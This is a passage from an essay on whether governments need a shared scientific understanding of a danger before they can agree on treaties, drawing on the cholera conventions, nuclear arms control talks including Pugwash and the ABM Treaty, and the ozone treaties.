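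British doubts about Koch had some scientific basis. He had found the bacterium in the intestines of people who died of cholera, but he could not give animals the disease with it, as his own method required. The British government sent two scientists, Edward Klein and Heneage Gibbes, to India to check his work. Klein reported finding the same organism in a Calcutta water tank whose users had stayed healthy. A committee of eminent doctors endorsed their report, and in 1886 a British scientific journal published the result as an "official refutation" of Koch. The government probably would not have gone to that much trouble if Britain had no ships using the Suez Canal.

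### What the governments finally signed

Fourteen governments finally reached an agreement at Venice in January 1892, but it was narrow. The convention covered only cholera, and only ships passing westward through the Suez Canal. It sorted these ships into three classes. A healthy ship could go through after a medical inspection. A ship was suspect if it had had cholera on board but no new case for seven days. It could go through without contact with the shore if it carried a doctor and disinfection equipment. An infected ship had to stop near Suez, land its sick and undergo disinfection. The delegates also reorganised the board in Alexandria that ran quarantine in Egypt.

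To prepare for the Venice conference, Austria-Hungary negotiated a draft with Britain the year before. France and others found the draft too lenient and had it tightened at Venice. Britain accepted inspections that it had refused at Rome, and in return most of its ships were delayed at Suez for hours instead of days.

Later conferences gradually expanded the agreement. At Dresden in 1893, European governments promised to notify one another of cholera outbreaks and limited the restrictions they could impose on travellers and goods. The 1894 Paris conference dealt with the Mecca pilgrimage, and the 1897 Venice conference dealt with plague. S4D4C, a European research project on science diplomacy, notes that international rules on quarantine, inspection and disinfection already existed when plague broke out in Oporto in 1899. In 1903 delegates merged the separate conventions into one. *Early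 International Health Efforts* records that they also agreed to establish a permanent health bureau. Governments created it in 1907 as the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, a forerunner of the WHO.

### Cooper's case for waiting

In a 1989 essay, *International Cooperation in Public Health as a Prologue to Macroeconomic Cooperation*, the economist Richard Cooper used this history to argue about cooperation in general. He reasoned that all the governments wanted to avoid cholera, so conflicting aims cannot explain why agreement took so long. They disagreed about how the disease spread, and therefore about whether a costly rule would help. Once scientists settled that question, governments agreed fairly quickly.

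Cooper thought economic policy in the 1980s was at the stage cholera policy had reached in the mid-nineteenth century. Politicians were urging the large economies to coordinate their budgets and interest rates. These countries all wanted growth and low inflation, but their economists disagreed about what a tax cut in one country would do to output in another. Cooper expected little from ambitious coordination until the economists agreed on how such policies worked. He did think cooperation could succeed, though, and in *International policy coordination* he lists global public health standards and air traffic control as examples that work so well that hardly anyone notices them.

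Governments that disagree about causes can still reach agreements, but those agreements may not help them. Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett (1988) showed this for economic policy. They took ten leading models of the world economy and supposed that American and foreign officials each believed one of them, while any of the ten might be true, which makes 1,000 combinations. The two sides could generally find a deal that both expected to gain from, but coordinating monetary policy left the United States better off in only 546 of the 1,000 cases. For cholera, this suggests that the 1851 convention might have done more harm than good if every government had ratified it, because it would have locked in long quarantines that later proved mostly unnecessary.

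### Did shipping decide the science?

The rival explanation is that governments adopted whichever theory suited their trade. The medical historian Erwin Ackerknecht argued in 1948 that the evidence for and against contagion was so evenly balanced in the first half of the nineteenth century that doctors' economic and political sympathies decided which side they took. Merchants and liberals hated quarantine, so they welcomed a theory that implied it was useless.

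The British record after the Suez Canal opened fits this well. When cholera broke out in Egypt in 1883, a year after British troops occupied the country, the British government sent a surgeon, William Guyer Hunter, to investigate. He concluded that the disease had arisen locally and had not come from India, which cleared British shipping of blame. Two years later he was one of Britain's delegates at the Rome conference. The historian Sheldon Watts (2001) argues that in the late 1860s, shortly before the canal opened, the chief sanitary official in British India, J. M. Cuningham, dropped the view that people spread cholera.

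Commercial interest explains less about the other governments. France and Italy also had large merchant fleets, but mostly favoured stricter controls. Peter Baldwin (1999), in *Contagion and the State in Europe*, puts more weight on geography. Countries that cholera reached first had reason to try to shut it out, while those further along its path had time to watch, prepare and learn that shutting it out rarely worked. Merchants also stood to gain from common rules, because they faced different ones in every port, and Fidler finds that commercial pressure helped to start the conferences and keep them going. Mark Harrison (2006) agrees that commerce was the main stimulus for reforming quarantine, but attributes part of the change to the long peace after 1815, which made European governments more willing to cooperate.

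The votes at Vienna are the best test between the two explanations, because the delegates there agreed that people carried cholera and still split over quarantine. Cooper's defenders can answer that the delegates understood only part of the problem, since knowing that travellers bring a disease does not tell anyone how long to hold them or whether to worry about cargo. That is a fair point, but the same answer could be given for any dispute that remains. It also does not explain the dispute at Rome over who would inspect ships that Britain wanted to leave alone, which a complete theory of cholera would not have settled.

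The timing also fits Cooper's argument poorly. Seven years passed between the failure at Rome and the convention at Venice, and some eminent scientists were still unconvinced when the delegates signed. In October 1892, nine months after the signing, Pettenkofer swallowed a culture of Koch's bacteria to show that they were harmless without the right soil, and had little more than diarrhoea. Evidence from Hamburg that autumn persuaded many doubters. Cholera killed more than 8,000 people in the city, which drank unfiltered river water, but largely spared neighbouring Altona, which filtered its supply.

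Still, in Fidler's account, germ theory helped diplomats write better-informed rules. Once they knew that cholera showed itself within about five days and that steam disinfected bedding, they could replace weeks of detention with an inspection and a disinfecting stove. Britain could accept this less burdensome rule. This probably reconciles the two explanations, because shared understanding helped mainly by leaving governments less to disagree about. They had already recognised their common interest in 1851.

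The conventions were effective in that governments ratified them and built on them, and they reduced the burden on trade. But they may have added little to the protection that clean water gave against cholera. The Venice rules applied to the Suez Canal, while the cholera that struck Hamburg had come overland through Persia and Russia. In 1894 Koch called the cholera treaties superfluous and said each country should "seize cholera by the throat and stamp it out" at home. Fidler judges that sanitary reforms within countries did more than treaties to reduce deaths from infectious disease in much of the West.

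The case therefore gives the understanding-first claim only partial support. As the claim predicts, no convention came into lasting force before doctors broadly agreed on how cholera spread. But the same decades also brought cheaper controls and a deal over the canal, and the effects of these changes cannot be separated from those of medical agreement in a single case. The case does refute the idea that a treaty follows once the danger is understood. Epidemics were not enough to produce a treaty either. They repeatedly led governments to negotiate, as Covid-19 did before the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, but the conferences in Constantinople and Rome ended with nothing signed.

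The first forty years of negotiations were still useful. While negotiating at Constantinople and Vienna, government delegates, not an independent body, agreed that travellers carried cholera. They could not find out why through negotiation, and had to wait for Koch to explain it.

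## What did private meetings of scientists do for nuclear arms control?

Delegates at the cholera conferences argued for decades about what caused the disease, but governments had no such dispute about nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, every government knew what one bomb could do to a city, and physicists in Washington and Moscow agreed on how it worked. The United States and the Soviet Union still took 18 years to sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests and 27 years to sign one limiting missiles. During that time, scientists from both sides met privately, most famously at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. There is good evidence that the scientists changed one another's minds, but much less that they changed what their governments did, although many people credit the meetings with making the treaties possible.

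### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, the new United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to prepare an American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's dams and power stations in the Tennessee Valley, chaired the committee's consultants. The most influential of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March.

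The consultants reasoned that inspectors could not stop countries from making bombs as long as each country ran its own atomic industry. The same uranium mines and reactors can serve a power station or a weapons programme, so an inspector would have to guess what a government intended. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. A country caught operating such a plant would be breaking the rules whatever it claimed to be doing, and the others would have time to respond. Adler notes that McGeorge Bundy, who later became national security adviser, considered the report the high point of American efforts at international control.

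President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June. The United States offered to place its atomic weapons production under the authority if other countries gave up making bombs and opened their facilities to it. But the United States would surrender its existing bombs only once the controls were working. Baruch also added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

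Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

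Both governments had understandable reasons. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and abandoned its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet government expected the authority to have a pro-American majority, and it did not want foreigners to travel around the country and see how weak the war had left it. The Americans faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe and refused to give up the bomb in return for a promise that nobody could check. They also tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, which is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet government.

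Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, distinguishes learning what nuclear weapons do from inferring what to do about them. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments had broadly the same facts, but the Americans inferred that the main danger was a secret Soviet bomb, while the Soviets inferred that it was the American monopoly on the bomb.

Someone who believes that shared understanding must come first can argue that it was missing in 1946, because the governments disagreed about how the danger arose. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim less useful as advice, because each government's view of the danger depended largely on whether it had the bomb, and no panel of physicists could have changed that. The consultants who agreed with one another were also all Americans. They devised a scheme that made sense to them, and their government then had to persuade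 a rival to accept it, though the rival had taken no part in designing it.

### Agreeing on how to catch a cheat

Of all the nuclear negotiations, the test-ban talks came closest to the sequence in which governments first reach a shared understanding of a risk and then negotiate. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing grew in many countries. Knopf finds that the protests pushed a test ban to the top of the American agenda despite President Eisenhower's earlier preference for other ideas, but that protesters had little influence over the details once talks began.

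A ban on nuclear tests would be worthless to either side if the other could test in secret. Before opening treaty talks, the governments therefore sent experts to determine whether secret tests could be detected. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 for this Conference of Experts. They were to leave the question of whether a ban was wise to politicians.

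Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect, because they release radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. Underground tests were harder, because they look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the stations could not identify. The experts finished their work before the governments opened formal talks at the end of October.

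The experts' agreement rested on data from a single underground explosion that the United States set off in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, and seismologists found that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. The Geneva network could identify explosions of about 20 kilotons only as well as the experts had promised it would identify explosions of five. When the Americans presented these results in January 1959, the Soviet delegates refused to reopen the experts' report because they suspected that the Americans were looking for a way to avoid a treaty.

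That suspicion had some basis, because American opponents of a ban were also looking for ways to cheat the network. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. In theory, this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300, so a 30-kiloton explosion would look like one of a tenth of a kiloton. American scientists explained the theory to their Soviet counterparts in Geneva in late 1959. The meeting ended without agreement, and Eisenhower complained that politics was guiding the Soviet experts. An American test in a salt cavity in 1966 showed that muffling works, though it weakened the signal by a factor of only about 70.

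The agreement, which weaker science had made possible, broke down when the science improved. If the governments had moved faster, they might have signed a full ban in the autumn of 1958, but it would have depended on a network that could not do what they expected. The new findings would then have given opponents a strong argument for abandoning the treaty.

Klaus Gottstein, a physicist who served as a science attaché at the German embassy in Washington, argues in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* that scientists make good negotiators in some respects because they respect facts, change their minds when proved wrong, and often find it easier than diplomats to get along with foreigners in their own field. He adds that they sometimes overlook political obstacles. In Geneva, the shared habits of science helped in August 1958 but failed a year later, when accepting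 new data would have meant accepting more inspections. Adler quotes the Norwegian analyst Johan Holst's observation that Western experts in this period often expected to convince the Easterners "by logical argument".

By the end of 1962, the remaining dispute was partly about the number of inspections. Scientists at that year's Pugwash conference in London had suggested using sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", which would require fewer foreign visitors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three black boxes on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. He wrote to President Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately said two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied saying this. The Americans wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven. The private exchange had led Khrushchev to believe he had met the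 American terms, and he was angry to learn that he hadn't.

More seismological research could have reduced the number of tremors that needed an on-site inspection, but it could not have settled how much spying the Soviet Union should tolerate or how much Soviet cheating the United States should risk.

### A treaty without underground tests

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow gave up on a full ban and took about ten days to finish a partial one. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Each government could check for the banned kinds of test from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors or black boxes.

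The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they still disagreed about. The treaty covered only what the two sides already understood in roughly the same way. This partly supports the claim that governments must share an understanding of a risk before they negotiate a treaty on it, because the treaty's ban closely matched what scientists agreed they could detect. But it also shows that governments can sign a treaty on part of a problem while still disagreeing about the rest.

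Shared understanding does not explain why the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Experts on both sides had known since 1958 how to detect tests in the atmosphere, and the science of detecting them had hardly changed by 1963. Khrushchev rejected a ban on atmospheric tests when Eisenhower offered one in April 1959, and again when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, and both superpowers had completed large series of atmospheric tests.

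The treaty worked as a public health measure. The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere and fallout declined, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing there for years. The treaty did much less to restrain the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

### Why a shield might be dangerous

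The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the best evidence for the influence of private meetings, because it rested on an idea that most people find strange at first. American specialists argued that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, could speed up an arms race and make war more likely, even though they seem harmless.

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles, and each believes it can deter an attack if 200 of its missiles would reach their targets in retaliation. A surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's missiles on the ground, leaving 200, so neither side dares to attack. Then one side builds a defence that can stop 500 missiles. It could now strike first and shoot down the surviving 200 when the other side retaliates. To be sure of retaliating successfully, the other side now needs 700 missiles to survive an attack. If an attack would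 still destroy four out of five, the other side needs 3,500 missiles in total.

The defence also makes a crisis more dangerous. If the side without a defence fires all its 1,000 missiles at once, 500 get through, but none do if it waits to be attacked. It therefore has a reason to fire first as soon as it thinks war is likely, and its rival knows this.

The argument assumes that both sides want to preserve their ability to retaliate. It makes much less sense to a general who plans to win a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's missiles before they launch. Many American officers thought it odd because it implied that the United States should leave its own cities undefended and perhaps not even aim at Soviet missiles. In the 1960s, the Soviet armed forces still gave priority to striking first if an American attack seemed imminent.

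Adler traces the idea to an American epistemic community of strategists, many of them at RAND, and physicists who had worked on weapons during and after the war. In the 1950s, RAND's Albert Wohlstetter showed that American bombers were vulnerable to surprise attack, which shifted attention from how many weapons a country owned to how many would survive. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this into a theory of arms control, in which rivals could cooperate to remove each other's reasons for striking first. In 1957, the engineer Jerome Wiesner worked on a government study that convinced him no defence could protect the population in a major nuclear war. In 1960, the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. It was so popular that the publisher rushed out a book version and sold all 20,000 copies of the first printing.

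Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, and other members of the community also took government posts. By the late 1960s, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was warning publicly of an "action-reaction" cycle in nuclear weapons. Yet in 1967, under pressure from Congress and the military, he announced a light missile defense called Sentinel, with 15 planned sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii.

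Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so neither McNamara nor his critics could point to a case in which missile defences had caused one. This lack of experience is central to Adler's account. As in Haas's theory, leaders who had no experience to guide them relied on experts. The understanding that the specialists wanted to share with Moscow was therefore based on reasoning about how frightened governments behave, and was less certain than Koch's account of cholera.

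### How the argument travelled to Moscow

Pugwash grew out of a manifesto that Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine other scientists and intellectuals issued in 1955, calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Later conferences were larger but still by invitation only, and participants spoke as individuals. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference, according to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a collection of archival histories. Pugwash fits the definition of Track II dialogue, although many participants also advised their governments.

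Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) gives the usual view that the Pugwash conferences laid the foundations for the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Gottstein adds the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Kubbig (1996) makes the boldest specific claim in *Communicators in the Cold War*, that scientists brought about a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position on missile defence. He gives much of the credit to a smaller Soviet–American study group, because the full conferences were too large for detailed work. Participants at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow first suggested such a group. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side from 1962, though Adler dates the group's first meeting to 1965.

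The argument could have influenced the treaty only if American scientists passed it to Soviet scientists, those scientists passed it to Soviet leaders, and the leaders' beliefs then shaped Soviet policy. Rani Martin's case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) examines each step, drawing heavily on *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

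The evidence for the first step is strong. In January 1964, two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. Later that year, after further informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. Martin thinks the delegation head probably would not have changed his mind by reading American journals, which discussed the issue in terms of American interests. The meetings also gave him time to get to know the people making the argument and decide that they meant it. Some other Soviet citizens came to oppose missile defences through their own thinking and reading, but Evangelista describes them as unusually independent.

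It is much harder to show that the scientists persuaded Soviet leaders. They certainly had access. Some knew members of the leadership, and the prime minister's daughter, Liudmila Gvishiani, attended several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. One regular Soviet participant worked for the KGB and may have reported directly to the leaders. But Martin found very little evidence of any scientist making the case to a leader in person. Soviet archives on the subject are so incomplete that this lack of evidence shows little either way.

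Soviet public statements changed later than one would expect if the scientists had quickly persuaded their leaders. In 1967, three years after the Udaipur meeting, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin was still telling the Americans that defences save lives and that the two sides should limit offensive weapons instead. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were under way, Soviet officials were arguing that defences could be destabilising. Martin warns that they may have used American language to signal that they were ready to negotiate, without believing the theory.

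### What else could explain the Soviet signature?

The Soviet Union had several other reasons to sign. Adler, who stresses the power of ideas, lists some of them in a note. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in technology. They wanted recognition as an equal power, better relations with the West, and money for the civilian economy. They could also see without Schelling's theory that a missile defence covering the country would be extremely expensive.

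Technical failure is probably the most serious alternative explanation. The Soviet Union had begun to build a defence around Moscow, but by 1972 its projects had disappointed and its own assessments were pessimistic. The United States was learning to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, which made defence even harder. If Soviet leaders had concluded that a national defence would never work, they could lose almost nothing by giving it up and take credit for an arms control agreement.

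Martin considers it about equally likely that the leaders had lost hope in the technology and that some of them were still optimistic. If they had lost hope, they would have signed regardless of what the scientists told them. If some were still optimistic, she thinks the argument about stability was crucial, because they would have been giving up something they believed in. But she acknowledges that they could also have heard the argument from American officials before and during the SALT talks. The chance that the private meetings decided the matter therefore seems to be below one half.

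In reply to a reader of the study, Martin wrote that she did not think Pugwash was necessary for the treaty, because the Soviets might have accepted an American proposal during bargaining. She considers that unlikely, though, and still believes Pugwash contributed a great deal. Another reader found it hard to reconcile her even odds with her conclusion that Track II dialogue can have "very large effects". The objection is fair, because giving leaders one more reason to do what they already lean towards is a smaller achievement than changing their policy, though a meeting that does so may still be well worth funding.

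The Soviets could also have learned the argument for limiting missile defence from the official talks. These began in November 1969, and the following April the Americans proposed limiting each side to very few missile defence sites. The Soviets accepted at once, which suggests that they had mostly made up their minds before the detailed bargaining and that the official talks had less influence. Their quick acceptance fits equally well with persuasion by scientists, earlier conversations with American officials, or loss of hope in the technology.

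Domestic protest explains much of why the United States signed the treaty. When the army began choosing sites for Sentinel near large cities, residents objected to the nuclear-armed interceptors. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which had a dozen major sites. The Senate split 50–50 on the first phase that August, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. After that, the Defense Department doubted that it would get the rest of the system. Its leaders decided that if Congress was going to limit the United States to a few sites, a treaty should limit the Soviet Union to the same number.

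Scientists mattered in that fight too. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about nine-tenths of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence opposed it. Scientists testified to Congress about what the system could and could not do, and gave senators who distrusted it technical reasons to vote against it. They may well have done more for the treaty in Senate hearings than at Pugwash. If so, this supports Adler's account better than Kubbig's. Adler stresses a national group of experts whose ideas the American government adopted as its negotiating position. In his account, those ideas spread to the Soviet Union later, helped by both private and official contacts.

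### How independent were the scientists?

Neither government left its scientists alone at Pugwash, whereas proposals for experts and civil society to build a shared understanding before governments negotiate often assume that the experts are independent. In the early years, Soviet authorities chose who could attend, watched what they said, and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. The historian Fabian Lüscher, whose work Martin cites, describes Soviet participants trying to stay loyal enough to keep their places while being open enough for Western colleagues to trust them.

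The archival histories show that the United States also supervised its scientists, though more loosely. Bundy, by then national security adviser, disliked Pugwash and in 1964 refused to arrange the presidential greeting that earlier conferences had received. Several American scientists knew him from Harvard and took the refusal as a warning. The physicist Bernard Feld wrote after the next conference that he had taken a more "establishment" attitude than usual because he felt people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test.

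The organisers also wanted people with government connections. According to Kraft and Sachse, Western leaders of Pugwash tried to include scientists from across the political spectrum, some of them close to the establishment, partly so that opponents could not dismiss the conferences as a communist front. These connections probably made influence possible. Soviet scientists without access to the leadership could have agreed fully with Ruina and Gell-Mann's paper without affecting Soviet policy. Pugwash is therefore weak evidence that dialogues among outsiders work. Martin similarly suspects that dialogues achieve much less when participants lack good access to officials or meet infrequently.

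The new archival work has not settled how much Pugwash achieved. Carola Sachse suggests that a conference planned for Moscow in April 1960 might have helped the test-ban talks if it had gone ahead on time, but nobody can check that. Evangelista, who wrote the collection's closing commentary, has argued for Pugwash's influence for decades, but he complains that many of the chapters hardly discuss its "actual impact" on war and peace.

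One of Martin's readers, a historian of arms control, worried that she might have chosen Pugwash because it had succeeded. Martin replied that she wanted to learn how much a Track II dialogue can achieve at its best, not what a typical one achieves.

### Agreeing for different reasons

*The Purposes of Arms Control*, a history of the ABM Treaty and the theories behind it, casts doubt on how much even the Americans agreed among themselves. It distinguishes three aims that people bring to arms treaties. Some want to reduce weapons and the influence of those who promote them. Others want stability, which means removing incentives to strike first. Others want an advantage over a dangerous rival. The article argues that successful treaties have often served more than one of these aims.

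Inside Nixon's government, Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief arms control official, Gerard Smith, wanted the treaty for the sake of stability and accepted the argument that missile defences were dangerous in themselves. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, did not accept that argument. They thought American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better defence than anything the Soviets could build. They supported low limits in 1970 because Congress would not pay for more defences, and they hoped to hold the Soviets back until Congress changed its mind.

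They soon regretted it. When the Senate seemed willing to pay for defences around missile bases in the Midwest, the Defense Department pushed for a treaty that would give the United States four sites and the Soviet Union one. Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger eventually agreed. The treaty that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and two years later they cut the limit to one.

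Laird and Packard got much of what they wanted. The treaty let both countries keep testing defences at agreed ranges and did not ban research on more exotic kinds. Either country could withdraw if it decided that the treaty threatened its "supreme interests". Smith's side would have preferred a complete ban, which would also have been easier to check. Smith's side could therefore regard the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while Laird and Packard could regard it as a pause until the technology improved. In the 1980s, advocates of nuclear disarmament also supported the treaty, because they thought that countries without defences would find it safer to cut their missiles.

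The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that the parties agree on what to do but disagree about why. If people in the same American government signed for opposite reasons, the treaty probably did not require Washington and Moscow to share a theory of nuclear war. Both governments did have to believe that, for the time being, they would be better off if neither built a large missile defence. An American who feared instability could believe that, and so could a Soviet official who thought his own country's defences were a waste of money.

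The two governments needed a common technical language. The treaty had to define which radars and missiles counted as parts of a missile defence, and how powerful a radar could be before it counted as such a part. The official delegations worked out those definitions. Martin found no sign that either government used the Pugwash meetings to exchange information about its plans.

The treaty kept missile defences small for three decades. The one clear violation was a large radar in Siberia, which the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 was illegal. It is less certain that the treaty slowed the arms race. Martin doubts that either country would have built a large defence in the 1970s even without it, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. She gives more weight to the better relations that followed and to the later talks that the treaty made easier. In 2002, the United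 States used the withdrawal clause to leave the treaty and build the defences that Laird and Packard had wanted to keep as an option.

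## How much was agreed about ozone, acid rain, forests and climate when governments negotiated?

Environmental treaties test the understanding-first claim better than the missile talks did. Governments already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but they needed scientists to tell them whether spray cans were thinning the ozone layer or British power stations were killing fish in Norwegian lakes, and the answers kept changing while delegates negotiated. The results of environmental negotiations also vary widely. Governments have almost eliminated the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and European countries have cut most of the sulphur pollution behind acid rain. But governments have never signed a global treaty to protect forests, and greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising despite three climate treaties.

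### The ozone treaties, date by date

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which would otherwise cause more skin cancer and eye disease and damage crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because these compounds hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs would therefore not break down until they drifted up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy thousands.

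Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, so this was a prediction that scientists could test only with models. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) reports that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and that most models included about 150 of them or fewer. The models' results rose and fell as chemists revised their measurements. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. It raised the estimate to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

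Formal talks began in 1982, while estimates of ozone loss were falling. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays, and together with Canada, Switzerland and several Nordic countries it wanted others to do the same. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of spare capacity, preferred a limit on CFC production capacity. Each side proposed a rule it could easily meet. In March 1985 they put off a decision on limits and signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty in which they promised to cooperate on research and share data.

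Two months later, three British scientists reported that the amount of ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, others thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity.

Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. American aircraft were still flying into the Antarctic ozone hole to find out which explanation of it was right. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had not discussed the hole because nobody could yet explain it. By the end of the month, the scientists on the flights had found that ozone was disappearing where chlorine compounds were most abundant.

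In March 1988 an international panel concluded that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone hole. It also found that ozone had declined by up to 3 per cent over the populated northern latitudes since 1969, but it was more cautious about the cause of this wider decline. That explains why the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), can write that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes, while other accounts say its report proved that CFCs deplete ozone.

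| Signing | What scientists broadly agreed on | What they did not know or still disputed | What governments promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | CFCs reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there | How much ozone would disappear, and whether any already had | Research, monitoring and exchange of data |
| Montreal, September 1987 | Ozone over Antarctica falls steeply every spring, and unlimited growth in CFCs would eventually thin the layer elsewhere | What caused the Antarctic loss, and whether ozone had declined elsewhere | To halve consumption of the main CFCs by 1999 |
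| London, June 1990 | Chlorine from industrial chemicals causes the Antarctic hole, and ozone has declined over northern countries | How much of the northern decline CFCs explain | To phase out the main CFCs by 2000 |

### Did the Montreal Protocol rest on consensus?

The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the Montreal treaty did not rest on consensual knowledge, although many diplomats remember it as a treaty that followed the science. From 1986 the United States and the European Community had the same three-volume scientific assessment, produced by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies. American officials took it as a reason for deep cuts because CFCs stay in the air for decades, while European officials took it as a reason to wait because the predicted losses were small and far off. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by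 95 per cent, and the European Community was prepared to accept a freeze and perhaps a cut of 20 per cent. They settled on 50 per cent, although that figure did not come from any model's estimate of a safe cut.

Litfin gives much of the credit to officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whom she calls knowledge brokers. They shifted attention from how much ozone would disappear, which scientists could not settle, to how much chlorine was accumulating in the atmosphere, which was easier to calculate. She also thinks the Antarctic hole influenced the delegates even though they kept it off the agenda, because it made waiting look reckless. According to India Environment Portal's review of her book, *Science backs the politically correct*, she sees knowledge and power as affecting each other and considers the theory of epistemic communities only a partial account of how policy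 develops.

Haas credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and officials with much of the treaty, but he too accepts that governments signed it before scientists had reached full consensus. His account also doesn't require every government to have shared the experts' view. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, he argues that the experts mattered most because they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the conditions in which other governments and companies had to decide. One of those conditions was the threat of American trade restrictions. At a hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether Chafee's bills to restrict CFCs had helped in negotiating a strong treaty, and Benedick said they had.

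Procedure also mattered, because a change in who prepares a negotiating position can alter it without anyone learning anything new about ozone. A rotating committee of three governments prepared the European Community's position. Once Britain, which opposed deep cuts, had left that committee, the others could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee.

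The remedy was also unusually cheap. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries dominated world CFC production, and that substitutes for many uses were becoming available at low cost. After the spray-can ban, American producers complained that European competitors had an unfair advantage, so a treaty binding both had some appeal for them. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, a study of the treaty by researchers who usually work on smaller shared resources such as fisheries, also concludes that circumstances were particularly favourable, for reasons including the small number of producers, the availability of substitutes and advances in science.

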